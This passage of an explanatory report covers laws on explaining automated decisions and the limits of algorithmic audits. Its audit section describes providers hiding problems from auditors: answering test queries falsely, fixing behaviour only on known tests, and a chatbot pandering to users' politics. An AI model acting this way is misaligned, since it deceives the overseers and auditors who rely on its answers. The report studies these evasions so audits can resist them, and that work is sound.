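Uber disputes this. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that most suspensions for suspected fraud were brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also considers the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two reasons for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers were affected in total.

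Uber said it would appeal, and *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) reports that it has done so. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR so far, but Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or reversed after years of appeals. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

Telling each driver exactly which trips looked fraudulent would have solved only part of the problem. Uber would still have broken the rule against solely automated decisions if the authority is right that nobody reviewed them. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, but the much larger fine mainly concerns how Uber made its decisions.

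The Platform Work Directive, a newer EU law, is stricter. A human must take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American credit law requires less explanation than the GDPR but applies to more decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not let a lender simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan.

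However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our refused applicant could therefore learn which factor counted against her without learning how long she would have to stay at her address. The law also gives her no right to have a person review the decision.

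California's new rules are closer to European law. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions must notify people beforehand. People can ask about the logic of the technology and how the business used its output to reach a decision about them. They can also opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human. Businesses do not have to disclose trade secrets. The underlying privacy law exempts much of the financial data that banks hold, so the rules are likely to matter more for job applicants than for borrowers.

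Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required deployers of high-risk systems to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much the system contributed to it. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026 and revisited the law's content in 2026, so a lender in Colorado should check the current text.

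The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means in most circumstances, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so it still counts if a member of staff approves every result without looking at it. British courts may take the CJEU's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case into account, but it does not bind them.

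### Could SHAP or a counterfactual meet these duties?

None of these laws specifies an explanation method. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanation methods measures technical performance, not legal compliance. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in estimates of how confident one can be in them.

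Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods suit which duties. They gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 for properties such as stability, and decided which of these properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, the overall score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}(F + R + C).$$

Here $F$ is faithfulness, the average of two marks, one for including every input that matters and one for including no others. $R$ is robustness, which combines stability with resistance to manipulation and gives resistance half the weight. $C$ is a mark for using few inputs. Dividing every mark by 5 gives the scores a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to their marks for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that searches for several varied counterfactuals.

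| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few inputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP does best of the ten methods, but this depends on its two perfect marks for faithfulness. Those marks seem too high given the evidence that SHAP can give zero to an input that matters, and that its values often do not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's score. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would fall to 0.67, level with DiCE. SHAP's high mark for stability is also generous for versions that use random samples, since rerunning them can change the main reason they give.

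Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights did not alter the ranking. They did not test the effect of changing the marks, which they assigned by reading the literature and revising a first draft from ChatGPT. They state that their scores indicate which methods are promising and do not prove compliance.

It seems more useful to ask what each duty requires and which parts a method could supply.

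| Duty | SHAP | Counterfactual | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the procedure applied (GDPR) | Can help staff find relevant inputs, but the raw numbers are unlikely to be intelligible | Could be enough in some cases | Which data it used, and how they led to the result |
| Provide human intervention (GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive) | No | No | A reviewer who can change the decision |
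| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Part of the main elements | Part of the main elements | What staff did with the output, and any other grounds for the decision |
| Document the system (AI Act, Article 11) | Can summarise behaviour across many cases | Too local to be the main evidence | Design records, data sources and test results |
| Give the principal reasons (US credit law) | Can rank candidate reasons, but the ranking depends on the comparison group | Shows what would have changed the result, which may not be the principal reason | A justified choice of comparison, and a check that the reasons are accurate |

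Counterfactuals fit the GDPR ruling better than SHAP values, because the court referred to changes in a person's data and applicants can understand counterfactuals without training. SHAP suits the American notice better, because the notice must give a short list of reasons. But an American lender using SHAP still has to justify its choice of comparison group, because that choice can determine the main reason.

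Lawyers have found the output of such methods hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. Górski cites similar research in tax law, where lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. Górski also complains that organisations often treat such methods as sufficient for compliance.

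*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that explanation rights are misleading because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different. This criticism is strongest if the law requires a single true reason for a complex model's output. It is weaker against the GDPR as the CJEU now reads it, because an organisation can state which data it used and how the result would have changed with other data, and can test those statements on the model.

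Under European law, an adequate letter to our refused applicant might list the data the bank used, including the two years it recorded at her address. The bank could also tell her that it relied on an automated score, that either a high income or ten years' residence would have secured the loan, and that she can ask a named member of staff to review the refusal. If she has lived there for 12 years, she would know to contest the recorded length of residence. The bank could write this letter from its records and a few queries to the model, without calculating SHAP values.

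## What can an audit establish, and what have mandatory audits achieved?

A refusal letter with these details would help an applicant correct her own record, but it would not show whether the bank wrongly refuses some groups more often than others. An algorithmic audit can show this, because the auditor compares many decisions against a stated standard. The value of the result depends on the auditor's independence and access, and on whether anyone has to act on it.

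### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system, as in the five-stage procedure for the hiring tool. In a contracted audit, the organisation pays an outside firm to examine it. In an independent audit, the examiner is someone the organisation neither chose nor pays, such as a regulator, journalist or researcher. Laws often call a contracted auditor independent. New York City's hiring law, for example, has employers hire their own auditors and treats them as independent if they have no financial stake in the employer or the result.

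Internal auditors usually see more than other auditors do but are less free to report what they find. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the term "evaluation" when the team that built the product audits it.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A model audit tests the scoring software. An application audit looks at the software in use, including the threshold and what staff do with the scores. A governance audit looks at how the organisation runs the system, for example whether anyone is responsible for correcting wrong addresses. A bank could pass a model audit and still fail the other two.

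In 2023, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, audited New York City's governance of its own use of AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that a follow-up in August 2026 found the city had only partly implemented the Comptroller's recommendations.

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that most serious errors come from flaws in what the organisation asked the system to do, although people look for a broken part to fix when a system fails. An auditor therefore has to consider the system's purpose and its actual effects as well as its code.

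### One disparity at different levels of access

Suppose 1,000 people born in the country and 1,000 recent immigrants apply to the lender that approves anyone who has a high income or has lived at one address for a long time. In each group, 800 would repay. The two groups have similar incomes, but few of the immigrants have lived at one address for long.

| | Born in the country | Recent immigrants |
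|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 496 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Would repay, but refused | 160 of 800 (20%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Would default, but approved | 120 of 200 (60%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

Among people who would repay, the lender refuses immigrants more than twice as often as people born in the country. Whether an auditor can discover this depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect everything inside the model and may retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers related records, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

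| Access | What the auditor can find out about the lender | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the lender would approve two groups of test applicants at different rates, and whether changing one trait changes a decision | Whether the people it refused would have repaid, and why it considers residence |
| Model internals | How the model combines its inputs, and whether a complex model infers birthplace from other data | The same |
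| Records and training data | How often the lender was wrong about each group, who chose residence as a criterion, and which alternatives they rejected | How the model would treat people unlike those in the records |

Even complete records do not show how many refused applicants would have repaid, unless the lender approved a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. More access to the model does not make up for missing records. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor cannot run any tests with the records alone, or examine the data behind the model with access only to its internals. To measure the disparity and trace it to the residence criterion, an auditor would want both the records and permission to query the model.

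Researchers disagree about how far an audit can rely on outputs alone. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), consider access to outputs the minimum for an informative audit, and well suited to AI because an auditor can query a system repeatedly to see how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour only on the test cases.

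Companies have altered what regulators see. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators searched for scams. According to the report, Meta monitored the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, so its platform seemed to them to have fewer scams than it did.

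A provider may need to falsify very few answers. If an auditor compares approval rates using 400 known test cases, half from each group, the provider can hide one percentage point of disparity by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider must answer a much larger set of cases without learning which ones the auditor will use. To be confident of passing, it would then have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection likelier. (Their theorem gives a number of false answers that would be enough, not the smallest number that could work.)

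The case for access to a model's internals is strongest for language models, because they can receive an almost unlimited variety of inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. An auditor who sees only outputs can try to rule out pandering only by collecting conversations in which it didn't happen. The auditor would have stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. An auditor can learn much more from querying a credit model with 20 inputs, so internal access adds less there.

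Companies object that such access could lead to their models being leaked. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a model on the company's servers without being able to copy it, or work at the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't give companies a reason to grant access voluntarily, so a law would probably have to require it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems in a model's outputs alone is weaker evidence than finding none in a full examination.

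### Acceptable explanations for unequal results

The gap between error rates of 20% and 45% does not explain any single refusal. The lender refused 504 immigrants, of whom 360 would have repaid and 144 would not, and the error rates do not show which group a particular applicant belongs to. They are a reason for the lender to review its rule, and perhaps all 504 cases, but they do not entitle any one of these applicants to a loan.

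Conversely, every person the lender refused, in either group, can receive the same true explanation: either a high income or a long residence would have secured the loan. Anyone who can query the model can confirm that this explanation is faithful. It does not mention birthplace because the model does not use it, and changing the birthplace in an applicant's file would not change the decision. Someone could therefore read all 744 refusal letters and find nothing wrong with them.

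The disparity arises because immigrants rarely have a long residence, so it appears only when someone sorts the decisions by group. An auditor who examines only the explanations will miss it, even if they can overcome the difficulty that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified in checking whether local explanations are accurate. A lender therefore could not answer a finding of unequal error rates by pointing out that each applicant received a correct explanation.

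### Choosing the standard

An audit's result also depends on the standard it applies. Of the immigrants the lender refused, 71% would have repaid, compared with 67% of the native-born applicants it refused. The lender treats the two groups almost alike by this measure, but very differently when the audit compares the share of each group's good borrowers that it refused. Both measures are calculated from the same decisions, so a lender that can choose between them can largely determine the audit's result.

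What Mökander and colleagues call ethics-based auditing assesses whether an organisation or its system acts consistently with stated principles that go beyond the law. A central limit of such an audit is that the principles have to come from somewhere else. Different definitions of fairness can be incompatible, and vague principles allow "ethics shopping", where an organisation picks whichever ones justify what it already does. Mökander and colleagues say that ethics-based auditing is not good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes. It can reveal which values a system embodies, but managers still decide what to do about them.

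They group the constraints on such audits as conceptual, technical, social, economic, organisational and institutional, but still conclude that audits should be part of a wider approach to managing ethical risks. That seems fair for an organisation that wants to find its faults, but one that wants only a favourable report can adopt principles it already meets.

People who work on audits want to remove some of this freedom. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 of them for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) and interviewed ten industry leaders. They concluded that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system passed an audit. They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors. They also want auditors to involve the people a system is most likely to harm. Auditors would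 gain business from compulsory audits, so their support is not surprising, but that is no objection to the recommendations on disclosure and evaluation.

An audit can use good methods and still change nothing. In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, campaigners and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The outcome depended on the institutional setting as well as the audit's design. Diakopoulos similarly describes audits as producing information that others must understand and use.

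### Audits as ritual or cover

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual of verification. Auditors often check an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, and organisations rearrange their work to make it easy to audit. For example, a bank could keep complete minutes of its fairness committee and still refuse 45% of the immigrants who would have repaid.

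A weak audit may also do harm by reassuring people. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, describe a growing industry in which firms such as KPMG and Deloitte market AI audits. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they warn of "audit-washing", where a company gains credit for an audit that gives false assurance about problematic or even illegal practices.

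One of their examples is the outside assessment that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain when it settles a privacy case. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts ruled against the company. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an external standard.

Independence alone does not solve the problem. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a former American Civil Liberties Union official and a civil rights lawyer to audit its civil rights record. The company published their highly critical 89-page report in 2020. But the auditors had no agreed standard to apply, and nobody could make the company follow their recommendations. Its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they called for.

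Goodman and Trehu respond to the charge by arguing for firmer audit rules, not for abandoning audits. Each audit regime has to specify who audits, what they examine, why and how. Financial auditing developed such rules during the twentieth century. A common standard would prevent companies from choosing easy questions and let people compare results across companies. Independent auditors and public results also make bad results harder to hide. The Facebook audit suggests that someone must also be able to enforce the findings.

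*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws calling for AI audits often leave the word "audit" vague. New York City's hiring law is more specific than most, which makes it a useful test of Goodman and Trehu's reply. It prescribes the statistics and requires both an outside auditor and publication.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

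*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the selection process may be discriminatory. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law also does not require audits to measure how often the tool rejects people who would have done the job well.

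For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage jobs.

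Employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot count the employers that fail to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

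Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A low ratio can help someone sue, so an employer may judge it safer to break the publication rule. This is evidence that published results can be skewed towards favourable ones, even when publication is compulsory, if nobody checks who has failed to publish.

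Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and one below 0.8 is enough for it to be counted in the 53%.

Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and the calculation leaves these people out. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

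$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose 20 more people in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues used this reasoning to find that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assigned the missing people to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

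The prescribed statistic can also hide a disparity. For tools that give scores, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

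Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose scores came from a random number generator. One auditor judged whether tools had "passed", even when it had no demographic data for most applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure.

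The law relies on complaints for enforcement, but applicants often cannot know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool should have been audited. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

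According to the Comptroller's newsletter, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Wright and colleagues had described the same gap two years earlier. An agency that mainly reads published audits will mostly scrutinise the employers that published them.

Enforcement may now be changing. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under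 the law when they wrote in 2025, so the penalties had probably given employers little reason to comply.

The law has still created a market for auditors and a body of public data. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them for jobs everywhere except in the city. Whether avoiding the tools helps applicants depends on how fairly recruiters decide without them, which the law does not require anyone to measure. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

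Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place in a standard format. This would stop employers from overwriting an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as several did. A regulator also needs the power to ask every large employer which tools it uses, because publishing audits would not reveal the employers that wrongly decide they need no audit.

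### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These companies make automated decisions about people when removing posts or suspending accounts. The act avoids several of the weaknesses in the New York law.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies need an audit | The employer, in practice | The European Commission, based on the number of users |
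| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| What the auditor checks | Selection rates by sex and race | Whether the platform meets its duties under the act |
| Where the results appear | On the employer's website | In a public report, from which the platform may remove confidential information |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing, under this law | The platform has a month to set out its response, and must justify any recommendation it rejects |

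The Commission publishes a list of the platforms that need an audit, so a missing report is visible at once. Platforms must also answer the auditor's recommendations, which gives a critical report more force than Facebook's civil rights audit had.

The auditor's question is broader but less exact. The act requires the platform to assess, among other things, the risk that its service contributes to discrimination. An auditor can report that the platform did this properly without measuring whether its software wrongly suspends one group more often than another. Power's criticism applies directly to this part of the audit, because the auditor is checking the platform's own system of control.

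Terzis, Veale and Gaumann foresaw a related problem in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), which examined the act's audit rules before the platforms published their first reports. They warned that traditional audit firms would bring their own standard procedures, and that tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors could dilute the more ambitious methods researchers had developed. When the first reports appeared in late 2024, large accounting firms had carried out most of the audits.
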